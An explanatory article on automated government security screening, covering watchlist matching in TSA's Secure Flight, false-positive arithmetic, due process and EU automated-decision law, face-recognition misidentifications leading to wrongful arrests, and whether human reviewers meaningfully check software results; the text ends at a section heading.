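# Automated security screening by governments: human judgement, appeal and accountability

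## How an automated security screen reaches a decision

In automated security screening, software sorts people by a list match, a rule or a score to decide whom a government will stop, refuse, check further or, in war, attack. States apply it to airline passengers, visa holders and people crossing borders, among others. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Risk-Based Approaches to Airline Passenger Screening*, screeners in American aviation have used crude behavioural profiles, security questions and ticket-purchase data since the early 1970s, and the lists of barred passengers that existed before September 11, 2001 proved ineffective. After the attacks, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the agency responsible for airport security, focused its early efforts on checking passenger records against such lists.

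Software seldom handles the whole process. Officials write the lists and rules, review some of the results and enforce the outcomes, so a fair account of any system has to distinguish the software's role from the officials'.

### From passenger data to a boarding pass

Secure Flight, which TSA began running in 2009, is a useful example because the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has publicly described how it works. GAO's *Secure Flight* (2014) describes how the system worked that year.

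The airline collects each passenger's full name, gender, date of birth, itinerary and, where available, passport details, and sends them to TSA about 72 hours before departure. TSA's software compares these details with two parts of the government's main watchlist of people it treats as known or suspected terrorists. People on one part, the No Fly List, may not board, and people on the other, the Selectee List, get a more thorough search. The software then removes any potential matches who have already cleared their names through a complaints process.

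A threshold sets how alike two records must be before the software treats them as possibly the same person. A loose threshold catches a listed man who spells his name differently on his ticket, but it also catches travellers who merely have similar names. The exact threshold is secret, but one of TSA's choices is known. When the agency began matching passengers against the rest of the watchlist in 2011, it left out records that lacked a full name or date of birth because they would have matched too many innocent people.

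The next step is human review, in which an official checks the automated result. TSA analysts go through the potential matches by hand and may consult other files, some of them classified. If they cannot rule a passenger out, the airline receives a message that blocks the boarding pass, and the passenger has to resolve the matter at the airport, where the airline can send new details or telephone Secure Flight. The process ends in normal boarding, a pat-down and a search of belongings, or refusal. *Can SFO rein in the feds?* (2026), a post by Papers, Please!, a group that campaigns against travel controls, stresses that the airline may not issue any boarding pass without an individual permission message from the government.

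Before a passenger is refused, a TSA analyst reviews the match, but decides only whether the traveller is the person on the list. Another agency judged whether that person was dangerous earlier, when it nominated the name. The software clears the great majority of passengers straight away, and the process as GAO describes it includes no analyst's review for them.

The last step, the action taken on a result, can change while the earlier steps stay the same. Papers, Please!, citing an April 2026 Reuters story, reports that TSA passed more than 31,000 Secure Flight records to Immigration and Customs Enforcement in about a year, leading to more than 800 arrests. Passengers had supplied the same details as before. Elsewhere, the same sequence can end in a revoked visa or, with Lavender, the Israeli military's system for marking suspected militants in Gaza, in an air strike.

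### Lists, rules and scores

Matching against a list is the simplest technique, and it can go wrong in two ways. The software may pick out the wrong person, or it may correctly pick out someone who should never have been on the list. Danielle Keats Citron's law review article *Technological Due Process* (2008) reports that tens of thousands of matches reached the Terrorist Screening Center, which keeps the watchlist, between 2003 and January 2006, and that more than half were misidentifications. One US Army major, who shared his name with a man convicted of plotting to bomb a Hindu temple, was pulled aside more than fifteen times. These figures predate Secure Flight, which also compares dates of birth, so they probably overstate the later error rate. It is hard to tell by how much, because TSA had no measure of how often its matching went wrong, as GAO found in 2014.

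A fixed rule or profile can select passengers without a list of names. TSA introduced such rules after a man who was not in the watchlist database tried to blow up an aircraft bound for the United States on December 25, 2009. Its analysts use current intelligence to work out which features of a traveller or journey might indicate danger. They give these criteria to the border agency, whose computers list the passengers who match. Those passengers get the thorough search although nobody has judged any of them individually to be a suspect. TSA keeps the criteria secret, but Papers, Please! recounts an example from air marshals who objected to a related programme called Quiet Skies. They said that anyone whose reservations showed a trip to Turkey would have a marshal on each US flight for the next several months. Even when the record of the trip is accurate, an official can learn very little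 about the traveller from such a match.

The third technique is a statistical score. Software compares a person with past cases and calculates how closely he or she resembles the ones of interest. The Intercept reported in 2018 that the Department of Homeland Security had hired a company, DataRobot, to build a model that would predict in under a second which passengers were high-risk, using little more than ticket records and demographic details. The department meant to add the model to free software for foreign governments that already did list matching and applied rules, so that one product would combine all the techniques. The contract also called for confirmed high-risk passengers to be added automatically to the watchlist used for list matching. The model was still in testing, so the report shows what the department wanted but not how well the model worked.

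Scores can also benefit travellers. Secure Flight uses them to identify low-risk passengers for quicker screening. TSA (2015) announced that the analysis behind each boarding pass also uses risk assessments from the airlines' own computer systems.

Face recognition is a form of scoring, though it can look like a list match because it returns a name. The software turns each face into a string of numbers and measures how close two strings are, and someone has to decide how close they must be to count as a match. Mobile Fortify, a phone app that US immigration officers use to identify people from their faces, relies on this kind of comparison.

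### Why most of the people flagged may be innocent

A false positive is a person whom the system flags but who does not meet the screening criterion. Even a very accurate screen produces many false positives when few of the people screened meet that criterion.

Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 travellers are real threats, and a screen catches 99% of the threats and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 99 threats and about 1,000 of the 999,900 innocent travellers. Of the roughly 1,099 people flagged, about 9% would be threats.

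In general, if *p* is the proportion of threats among all travellers, *s* the proportion of threats the screen catches and *f* the proportion of innocent people it wrongly flags, the share of flagged people who are threats is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is tiny, innocent people far outnumber threats among those flagged. With 10 threats in the million instead of 100, the same screen flags about 10 threats and still about 1,000 innocent people, so the share of flagged people who are threats falls to 1%.

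Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. The last two rows of this table use invented but plausible settings.

| Screen | Threats present | Threats flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged who are threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 100 | 99 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| The same screen, fewer threats | 10 | about 10 | about 1,000 | 1% |
| Stricter: catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 100 | 80 | about 100 | 44% |
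| Looser: catches all, wrongly flags 1% | 100 | 100 | about 10,000 | 1% |

The stricter setting stops 900 fewer innocent people but misses 20 threats instead of one. Which setting is better depends on how bad a missed attacker is compared with a wrongly stopped traveller. This is a policy question that no formula can settle, even when an engineer makes the choice.

The table also shows why claims of "99% accuracy" deserve suspicion. In the first example, a useless screen that flagged nobody would be right about 99.99% of travellers, while the real screen is right about 99.9%. Gadeir Abbas, a lawyer who has fought the watchlists in court, told The Intercept that even a 99% accurate predictor would produce millions of false positives. His claim is right if he meant that the predictor wrongly flags 1% of innocent people. Citron cites a figure of 400 million passengers a year for the border agency's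 risk-scoring system, and 1% of that is four million.

Screening can still be useful. In the first example, a flagged traveller is about 900 times as likely to be a threat as a traveller picked at random, and if the consequence is ten minutes at a search table, most people would accept that. If the consequence is arrest, a 9% chance that the person is a threat is a terrible basis for it. A second check can make the result much more reliable, but only if it brings new information, so it isn't enough for an official to reread the record that triggered the flag. If the 1,099 flagged people took another test that was just as accurate and made its mistakes independently of the first, about 98 threats and one innocent person would remain flagged.

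Thresholds will probably also drift towards flagging more people, because missed threats are more likely to be corrected than false alarms. Citron points out that if a terrorist slips through, somebody will study the algorithm and fix it, but if it flags a four-year-old (an airline did turn away a boy of that age), probably nobody will.

### What procedure the state owes

Due process is the procedure a government owes someone before or after it takes something from them. It usually consists of notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. The American test for how much procedure is enough comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a dispute over disability benefits.

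George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to tell him that his disability appeared to have ended and why. He replied in writing, and the payments stopped. Eldridge argued that the government owed him a hearing first, but he lost by six votes to two, according to FindLaw.

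To reach that result the U.S. Supreme Court weighed three things:

1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake, and how far additional procedure would reduce that risk;
3. the government's interest, including the money and work that additional procedure would cost.

The majority reasoned that Eldridge's interest was real but limited, because the programme did not depend on financial need and he would get full back pay if he won later. It considered the risk of error modest, since such cases usually depend on medical reports, and thought hearings for everyone would be expensive. Justice Brennan, dissenting, noted that the bank had meanwhile foreclosed on the Eldridge home and that the family was sleeping in one bed.

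The case does not allow agencies to make decisions without notice or reasons. Eldridge had the agency's reasons, a summary of the evidence and access to his file before the money stopped, and the Court relied on this when it excused the agency from a hearing. The Court described notice of the case against a person and an opportunity to answer it as the essence of due process, and a traveller selected under a secret rule starts with neither.

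### Citron's argument

Citron thinks automation undermines something more basic, the long-standing division in American administrative law between two kinds of agency action. When an agency decides about a particular person on that person's facts, it owes them an individual hearing. When it makes a general rule, hearing everyone would be impracticable, so the public gets a chance to comment on the draft instead. Each safeguard makes up for the absence of the other.

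An automated system makes rules and decides individual cases at the same time. Programmers change a legal rule when they turn it into code, often without noticing, and the code then applies the changed rule to each case. Citron's main example is Colorado's benefits system, into which programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules between 2004 and 2007. One of them denied Medicaid to women with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that appeared in no statute. The public had no chance to comment on these rules because they were not officially rules, and a hearing was little help to a claimant who could not see them. Citron imagines a woman who loses her flat, stays with her sister for two weeks and then sleeps on the street, but whom the software does not count as homeless. A clerk may have entered the facts wrongly, or the code may wrongly exclude anyone who has stayed with a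 relative. The woman cannot tell which happened, so she does not know which safeguard to use.

Her evidence is about welfare and applies only partly to security screening. Analysts write TSA's rules deliberately, rather than programmers creating them by accident, and according to GAO, the department's civil rights, privacy and legal offices reviewed the rules every quarter in 2014. The gap between the two safeguards does carry over. A 2008 TSA regulation said that matching against the No Fly and Selectee Lists would normally be enough, but allowed wider matching where security considerations warranted it. TSA's lawyers told GAO that this covered the new rule-based lists. The public could therefore read the regulation, but the criteria used to select people stayed secret from both the public and the passengers selected.

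Another objection is that human officials often merge rules and decisions too. A border officer who privately distrusts one-way tickets has made a rule and applied it, without leaving any code for others to inspect. Citron concedes something similar when she cites research on front-line welfare staff who invent policy as they go. The difference is largely one of scale, because an error in code affects every case the code is applied to, while one officer's hunch affects only the people in that officer's queue.

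Citron's complaint about *Mathews* also rests on scale. She fears that courts will count the whole cost of finding an error but only one person's benefit. Suppose an expert charges $100,000 to find a flaw in the software, and the flaw costs each victim $500. The fee far exceeds one victim's loss, but once programmers have fixed the code, everyone after that benefits at almost no extra cost, and the savings match the fee after 200 people. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *Mathews* that the risk of error in the generality of cases should shape procedure, which leaves room for courts to count everyone's benefit. Citron is more pessimistic about the No Fly List, because the government withholds both the data and the algorithm on national security grounds, and she expects courts to give that interest great weight.

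### The worry as an argument

The general case against letting software settle these matters can be put in four premises and a conclusion.

In some screening systems, the software's output determines the outcome in practice, no matter who formally signs the decision.

*Premise 2:* A decision that an official has reasoned through has some value, to the person screened or to the public, that a match or a score lacks.

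The third premise is that people often do not know the reasons for the software's result and so cannot challenge them, that outsiders cannot find out how often the software is wrong, and that some of the harm cannot be undone.

*Premise 4:* When the result is wrong, nobody has to justify it to a body that can impose consequences.

Governments that run such systems refuse people or use force against them without the safeguards that normally justify doing so. They should either restore those safeguards or return the decision to an official.

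Whether software decides the outcome, and whether anyone can challenge it or answer for it, are questions of fact, and the answers may differ between systems. The value of an official's reasoning is a separate question. Someone who believes that machines make fewer mistakes than officials can accept that today's systems are secret and unaccountable, and propose to make them open and accountable while still letting the software decide. The only premise left for opposing that proposal is that an official's reasoning has value.

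## When the machine's result is the decision

Two tests can identify who decided a case. The formal test is who had the legal power to act and signed for the result. That is nearly always an official, such as a border officer who refuses entry or a judge who issues a warrant. The practical test is whose output settled the outcome. Whoever or whatever meets the practical test is the primary arbiter of the case, even if somebody else signed.

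The tests often give the same answer. If a TSA analyst studies a potential watchlist match and rules the passenger out, the analyst made the decision by either test. They give different answers for the great majority of passengers, whom Secure Flight clears without an analyst's review. TSA is formally responsible for those clearances, but software determined the outcome. Few passengers complain, because they are allowed to fly. Problems arise when software determines a refusal or an arrest in the same way.

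Almost any piece of evidence can tip a close case, so "settled" needs a tighter meaning. Software output settles a case when a different output would have changed the outcome, but contrary evidence of the kind people normally have would not. Suppose an officer arrests a man after weighing a face match along with his documents and answers. She would have let him go without the match, but she would also have let him go if he had produced a valid passport. The match is therefore one of her reasons, and she is still the one making the decision.

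A high rate of agreement between officials and software doesn't show that the software is in effect making the decisions. Suppose a bank refuses 98 of 100 applicants with poor credit scores. That rate could be the same whether the scores changed few outcomes or many. If a clerk reading the same files without the scores would have refused 95 of those 98, the scores changed three outcomes. If the clerk would have refused only 40, they changed 58.

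### How European law draws the line

European Union law has to define automated decisions because it attaches duties to them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

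*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) narrowed an apparent loophole in the word "solely", by which an organisation could put a clerk between the software and the customer and call the decision human. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), gave the judgment in December 2023. Lawyers usually call it SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, named in the judgment only as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked the agency for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. Relying on the formal test, it added that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

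The Court considered three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, here the probability that a person will repay a loan. The second condition was clearly met because SCHUFA's software produced that probability automatically. On the third, the judges relied on the referring German court's finding that lenders drew "strongly" on the score and that a poor one led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court therefore concluded that the score was itself a decision.

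Because the Court treated the score itself as the decision, only human involvement in producing the score mattered, and there was none. The Court did not need to find out how carefully anyone at the bank had read OQ's application.

The judges also worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to OQ, because it would have decided nothing. The bank might have to explain it, but generally wouldn't have the information. OQ could then learn nothing even if both companies followed the rules. For that reason the Court refused to treat the score as merely a preparatory step.

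Article 22 is in principle a prohibition, so it applies even if the person never objects, and a score of this kind is unlawful unless it fits one of the exceptions. A law that authorises automated decisions must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and challenge the result. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, stresses that the ruling extended Article 22 to service providers that generate a score for someone else to use.

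SCHUFA is the clearest case of a major court adopting the practical test, though it leaves the test rather loose. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, points out that the Court relied on the referring court's description of how much lenders depend on the score. The Court set no percentage and no method for measuring dependence. "Almost all cases" is a rate of agreement, and a security agency could argue that its officers agree with the software because they looked at the evidence and the software was right. The worry about missing information is also weaker when one agency both runs the software and acts on its results, since that agency can explain the logic if a court orders it to.

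Police work is covered by the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 rather than the GDPR. Article 11 of the directive requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises those decisions and provides safeguards. The safeguards must include at least a right to human intervention. Unlike the GDPR, the directive makes no exceptions for consent or contract.

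In SCHUFA the Court was interpreting the GDPR, not the directive, but the two provisions use the same key words. If a score that a bank follows counts as a decision, a score that detectives follow in the same way probably should too. But a parliament can authorise its police to act on such scores, and national security work falls outside both laws.

### A face scan on the street

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 22, so Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) can use Mobile Fortify without having to classify its output as a decision or as advice. The app is a good test of the definition because officers receive its result while deciding whether to let someone go.

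An officer starts a scan by pointing a phone's camera at a person's face. According to an internal Department of Homeland Security document summarised by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which catalogues changes in American immigration policy, the photograph goes to the Traveler Verification Service. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) runs this face-matching system. If the system finds no match, the officer can use the phone to capture the person's fingerprints, and software compares them with records in IDENT, the government's largest biometric collection.

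404 Media's *Inside ICE's Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*, which draws on the app's user manuals, reports that the software compares a person's face with 200 million images. The app links records from the State Department, CBP, the FBI and the states. The officer can see the person's name, date of birth, nationality and immigration file number, and whether an immigration judge has ordered their deportation. ICE may add commercial databases later.

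People cannot refuse the scan. 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* reports that the department keeps their photographs for 15 years, including those of US citizens. It also keeps photographs that matched nothing. A failed search therefore gives the government a new record of the person scanned, who doesn't learn whether the officer now takes him for a citizen without a file or a foreigner without one.

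Searching so many images is much harder than comparing one face with one passport. If the software wrongly pairs two strangers' images at a rate *q*, and it searches *N* images of other people, the chance of at least one wrong match is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

If *q* is one in a billion, someone who isn't in a collection of 200 million images still has about an 18% chance of matching a stranger. At one in ten billion, the chance falls to 2%. These rates are invented, and the formula treats every comparison as independent, but they show why a tiny error rate per comparison doesn't make a search of this size reliable. ICE had used the app in the field about 100,000 times by February 2026, according to a WIRED report that the Tracking Project cites. If one scan in a thousand had returned the wrong person, the app would have made about 100 misidentifications.

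A Mobile Fortify result combines an identification with a record. The software matches a face to a person, and the record contains what the government believes about that person. If an immigration judge ordered the deportation, a human did reason through the case, but that reasoning applies to the person scanned only if the match is correct. Secure Flight also combines a match with a record, but an analyst checks the match first, whereas with Mobile Fortify the officer on the street decides whether and how to check it.

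ICE's instructions to that officer about conflicting evidence are therefore crucial. Representative Bennie Thompson, a Democrat who has questioned the app in Congress, says ICE officials described a match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status and said an officer may trust it over a birth certificate. 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* also reports the claim as something ICE told lawmakers. The claim comes from a politician's account of a briefing rather than the text of a rule, and officers in the field may behave differently. In October 2025, the department publicly responded to questions about its use of face recognition by saying it would neither confirm nor deny its methods, although CBP confirmed that agents were using the app.

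ICE has some grounds for relying on a face match, which links a person to a file. A birth certificate has no photograph, so an officer can reasonably wonder whether it belongs to the person holding it. That makes the certificate incomplete evidence, but it should still count. An officer who follows the instruction Thompson describes would meet both conditions for a machine arbiter, because the app's output would determine the result and a birth certificate, the best document an ordinary American is likely to own, would not change it.

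A 2025 immigration raid in Oregon shows that "definitive" is the wrong word for the app's results. Agents scanned a woman to establish her identity, and the app returned two different names, both wrong. 404 Media learned of this from a CBP official's testimony. One case can't establish an error rate, but it does refute a claim of certainty. Even without knowing who she was, the agents could see that the app had made a mistake, because the two names differed. She was already in detention when they scanned her, so officers, not the software, had made the first decision about her.

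Some local police forces that help with immigration enforcement have a sister app, Mobile Identify. After a scan, the app displays an instruction either to contact ICE, so that ICE can detain the person, or to let the person go. This design is more extreme than Mobile Fortify's by the practical test, because the app supplies a conclusion as well as information, though the local officer can still ignore the instruction.

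Illinois and Chicago sued federal agencies over their conduct during Operation Midway Blitz, an immigration crackdown that began around Chicago in September 2025. The Illinois Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenged a "Biometric Scanning Policy" as unlawful, along with warrantless arrests and the use of tear gas. Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the suit in a ruling dated November 30, 2026.

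Ellis dismissed the suit for lack of standing, the requirement that plaintiffs show a harm that the court can remedy. Illinois and Chicago wanted an order restraining future conduct, but federal agents had largely moved on to Minnesota by the time they sued in January 2026, and Ellis considered the threat of a repeat in Illinois too speculative. The Chinese-language newspaper World Journal reports in *伊州與芝城提告移民執法過當案 遭駁回* that she made no finding on whether the tactics were lawful, so the government cannot cite the ruling as approval of face scans.

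The plaintiffs may refile until February 1, 2027. Ellis allowed a narrower complaint tied to policies that the agencies still enforce, according to *Obama Judge Tosses Pritzker's Lawsuit* (2026), an article on the conservative site Townhall. Scanning could qualify if the state can show that agents still scan people in Illinois. Scanning also continued elsewhere. In *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) describe agents in the Minnesota operation scanning people before they knew whether those people were citizens. They also argue that face recognition has historically been less accurate on darker skin. If so, a habit of trusting the app over documents would hurt dark-skinned people most.

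### When police treat a match as probable cause

American courts have got further with police face recognition than with ICE's app, because people who have spent time in a cell can show a past harm and sue for damages. The main question in these cases is whether the police had probable cause, meaning a reasonable factual basis for suspecting someone, which the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires for an arrest.

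The most direct answer came in November 2026 from a Kentucky case, *Osorio v. Kilmer*. The fullest account of the facts is *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, in the Argentine legal newspaper Diario Judicial. In August 2024 a man with a fake Texas driving licence tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. A security camera captured his face clearly, and Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still image through face-recognition software, which linked it to a police photograph and to a Facebook profile in another name. Kilmer concluded that the culprit was the man in the police photograph, Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska.

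According to Osorio's complaint, the two men's heads, haircuts, features and complexions differed, and they had little in common beyond being black and having facial hair. Kilmer nevertheless swore that the men matched and that he had found the photograph "using investigative tools". He did not mention face recognition. Police arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025, and he spent 15 days in custody. A grand jury indicted him in March. Prosecutors dropped the case in May, after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska when the other man tried to cash the cheque.

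Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to throw out Osorio's suit, writing that the Fourth Amendment does not let a detective delegate the assessment of probable cause to AI. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes him as ruling out arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". His reasoning is an American version of the practical test. Kilmer had signed the complaint, so under the formal test he made the decision, but the judge was troubled by the allegation that Kilmer had exercised no independent judgement.

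To show that any reasonable officer would have known better, Meredith imagined a detective who walks down a street asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, about each passer-by. He granted that face recognition is probably more reliable than the toy, but saw little difference in principle between trusting one without question and trusting the other. The comparison is a bit unfair, because a decent face match, unlike a random answer, can make a person far more likely than a stranger to be the culprit. The ruling is more convincing where it relies on the absence of any other link to Osorio, his different appearance, and the police department's own policy that a match is only a lead.

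Meredith also considered an earlier case that officers had won despite relying on an FBI file without verifying it. He held that failing to check the FBI's work is materially different from failing to check an AI result. So officers may sometimes rely on someone else's conclusion. The difference could be that the FBI is more reliable, in which case officers might one day be allowed to rely on a sufficiently accurate matching program too. Or it could be that people at the FBI did some investigating, and then better software would never be enough.

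The ruling has a narrow reach for now. At this stage the judge must assume that Osorio's version is true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and evidence may still give the detective a defence. Other courts don't have to follow a trial judge's ruling. ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* records that an Ohio trial court threw out evidence from a search because a detective had concealed that a face match had led to the warrant. An appeals court reversed that order in September 2025 and sent the case back.

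Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, is suing over the same practice after a much longer detention. She spent six months in jail because of a false facial recognition match. According to *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, September 2026), her complaint alleges that police in North Dakota treated the match as probable cause without corroborating it. No court has yet decided whether that is true. If it is, officials relied on software that matched a woman in another state, and they did not check the match for months.

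### Whether the officer always decides

An obvious objection is that officers still make the decision. They choose whom to scan, look at the result and are free to ignore it when deciding whether to arrest someone. On this view, a match is information, like a tip from a neighbour, and saying that machines decide only gives officers an excuse.

The reply is right that the officer has the legal power, and letting him off because he used an app would be a bad mistake. Osorio is suing a detective rather than a program. But SCHUFA could say the same about its customers, since the bank is always the one that refuses the loan. The reply shows only who formally made the decision, which nobody disputes.

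Officers' freedom to disagree with the software is a better argument. If they regularly reject matches that conflict with other evidence, then they make the decision and the software advises them. An arrest in Reno, Nevada, is a nearly ideal test, because the officer had strong evidence against the match. In September 2023 a casino's face-recognition system flagged Jason Killinger as a man whom the casino had banned for falling asleep on the premises. Officer Richard Jager found that Killinger had several identity documents, including a driving licence that met the federal Real ID standard, with his photograph and a different name from the banned man's. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that Jager telephoned his sergeant, who told him to arrest Killinger so that fingerprints could settle who he was. It also reports that Jager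 suspected Killinger of having an accomplice at the state licensing office.

The software belonged to a private company, and people took every step after the alert. Yet once Jager took the match as certain, he treated the licence, which should have settled the matter, as evidence of a conspiracy. He testified in January 2026 that an arrest on a face match required corroboration and that he had none. The sergeant's idea of seeking a further, independent check was sensible, but no one would carry it out until Killinger was a prisoner.

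The mistake was easy to see. A detective, Monique Sheahan, later watched footage of the banned man and saw that he and Killinger were different people, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. The casino's security director put the system's false positives at around 10%, while a former guard put them at up to half and recalled wrong matches with similarity scores of 100%. A similarity score isn't the probability that two images show the same person, but an officer who reads "100%" could easily take it that way.

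More people took part in Osorio's case. A judge issued the warrant, other officers carried it out and a grand jury issued an indictment. None of them could correct for the weakness of the match if nobody told them about the match.

After a man tried to lure a girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, in November 2023, the sheriff's office searched a face-recognition database with a surveillance image. The search returned Robert Dillon's photograph as a 93% match. A restaurant employee then picked him from a photo line-up, and police obtained a warrant (WUWF, *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest*, 2026). Dillon, who lived about 300 miles away, spent a night in jail, and prosecutors eventually dropped the charges.

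The line-up is weaker corroboration than it looks, because the software had chosen Dillon for his resemblance to the man on the video. Suppose a witness picks the true offender 60% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time. A pick then multiplies the odds of guilt by six. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom the witness would pick 50% of the time, a pick multiplies the odds by only 1.2. These figures are made up, but choosing a suspect for his resemblance does make a pick weaker evidence. The problem is worst when the real offender isn't in the database, because then every face the software returns belongs to an innocent person.

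Evidence that did not depend on Dillon's face suggested he was not the suspect. The American Civil Liberties Union's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on his behalf, alleges that a search of licence-plate cameras had placed his vehicles outside the county around the day of the incident, and that the officer left this out of the warrant application. The witness had also said the suspect was a regular at the restaurant, and Dillon, who lived five hours away, could hardly have been one. If the complaint is accurate, the officer had enough evidence to reject the match and withheld it from the one person responsible for checking his application.

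These cases cannot show how often officers defer to software. A man whom the police let go after glancing at his licence has no reason to sue, so the court files contain mostly failures. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, count fourteen people in the United States known to have been wrongfully arrested after a false match. That is a minimum, because some victims never learn that software was involved, and we can't calculate a rate from it without knowing the number of searches. The cases do show that a machine's result can be the decision. In Reno, showing the officer a valid licence did not change the outcome, but a different result from the software would have.

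An officer who always follows the app has still decided to trust it. But that decision is a general rule of the kind Citron worried about, and the officer could adopt it before meeting anyone it applies to. An agency could measure whether its officers have adopted such a rule. For Mobile Fortify, the agency could look at the scans in which a person produced a passport or birth certificate that contradicted the app, and count how many times the officer let the person go.

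## Whether a human reviewer makes a real difference

A detective, a judge and a grand jury all handled Alain Osorio's case, and none of them caught the false match. Adding officials to an automated process therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will think the case through. A reviewer's effectiveness depends on the conditions of the job.

Most obviously, a reviewer needs time. Israeli officers reportedly spent 20 seconds on each target Lavender identified, which is too short to do much except confirm the result. A reviewer also needs evidence from outside the software that could show its result is wrong, which TSA's analysts have when they open other files on a passenger. Finally, she needs the authority to reject the result. In Reno, Officer Jager had Killinger's driving licence, but he telephoned his sergeant, who told him to make the arrest.

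The remaining condition, which is easy to overlook, is that disagreeing with the software must not be harder or riskier for the official than agreeing with it. If she clears a flagged traveller who later attacks someone, an inquiry will find her name on the file. If she confirms the flag and the traveller is innocent, usually nothing happens to her. An agency can unintentionally worsen this imbalance, for instance by asking for written reasons only when an official overrules the software. Review that meets all four conditions is meaningful.

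### How to tell whether review works

An agency can meet these conditions and still have poor reviewers, so results matter too. The rate at which reviewers overrule the software is a natural measure, but it can be misleading. If an official reviewed everyone flagged by the screen in the earlier example, they would review 99 threats and about 1,000 innocent travellers.

| Reviewer | Innocent people cleared | Threats cleared | Share of the remaining people who are threats |
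|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms everything | 0 | 0 | 9% |
| Clears five in six at random | about 833 | about 82 | 9% |
| Clears five in six innocent people and one threat in ten | about 833 | about 10 | 35% |

The last two reviewers overrule the software at similar rates. The one who picks at random shortens the list but releases most of the threats, and the people she leaves on it are, on average, no more likely to be threats than those on the original list. A reviewer makes a real difference only if she overrules the software more often when it is wrong than when it is right. To measure this, someone must find out the right answer for at least a sample of cases.

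### Passenger records in the European Union

The European Union's air passenger system is a good test of whether a human reviewer restores judgement, because the law requires a person to check every match and officials have published figures on the outcome.

A passenger name record, or PNR, is the file an airline keeps on a booking. It includes the passenger's name, itinerary, contact details, payment method and baggage. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send these records to a national office called a Passenger Information Unit for every flight between the EU and a non-EU country. Member states may extend this to flights within the EU.

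The European Commission (2020) described the process in its review of the directive's first two years. The records arrive 24 to 48 hours before departure, and software compares them with databases of people and objects that the authorities are looking for. It also applies "pre-determined criteria", which are rules for finding suspects the police don't yet know about. A rule might select passengers who booked through a travel agency popular with traffickers, or whose luggage doesn't suit the length of their trip. Staff then review each match and either confirm or discard it. Only confirmed matches go to the police, customs or another authority, which decides what to do about the passenger.

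These reviewers disagree with the software most of the time. In 2019 the software flagged 0.59% of passengers and the units passed on 0.11%, so they discarded about 81% of the people flagged. In 2018 the figures were 0.25% and 0.04%, so they discarded 84%. The Court of Justice of the European Union, using the same document, said that "at least five out of six" matches proved wrong after review in both years, which is slightly too high for 2019 on the Commission's rounded percentages. These figures are evidence against the view that officials approve whatever a computer gives them.

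They don't show that the reviewers were right, though. Some countries tell their units not to forward matches for offences outside the directive, so a reviewer may discard an accurate match with someone wanted for a minor offence. The matches that reviewers forwarded could also be wrong. Staff in some countries complained to the Commission that the police seldom told them how a case had ended. The police gave reasons including confidentiality and the length of investigations, and in one country they believed national law gave them no basis for reporting back on individual cases. Without knowing how cases ended, a reviewer can't learn from her mistakes, and her managers can't tell her decisions from those of the random reviewer in the table.

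Most reviewers are surely better than random. When a passenger has the same name as a wanted man, a different date of birth is often enough to show that they are different people. But the European Data Protection Board (2021), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, noted that reservations do not always include a date of birth, because airlines collect the data for their own purposes. In those cases, a European reviewer may be unable to decide whether the match is correct, even with all the time and authority she needs. TSA avoids much of this problem by collecting every passenger's date of birth.

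Reviewers probably have little time as well. The Board estimated that the system would flag about 5.45 million people a year, of whom officials would screen out 4.4 million by hand. The estimate is rough because it applies the 2019 rate to 2018 passenger numbers and assumes that the units receive records for nearly all international flights. If it is about right, the units together handle some 15,000 matches a day. At five minutes each, that would occupy around 280 full-time staff, and at 20 minutes each, more than 1,100. Whoever sets the budget therefore also limits how long an official can consider each passenger, perhaps without discussing it in those terms.

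### What the Court of Justice required

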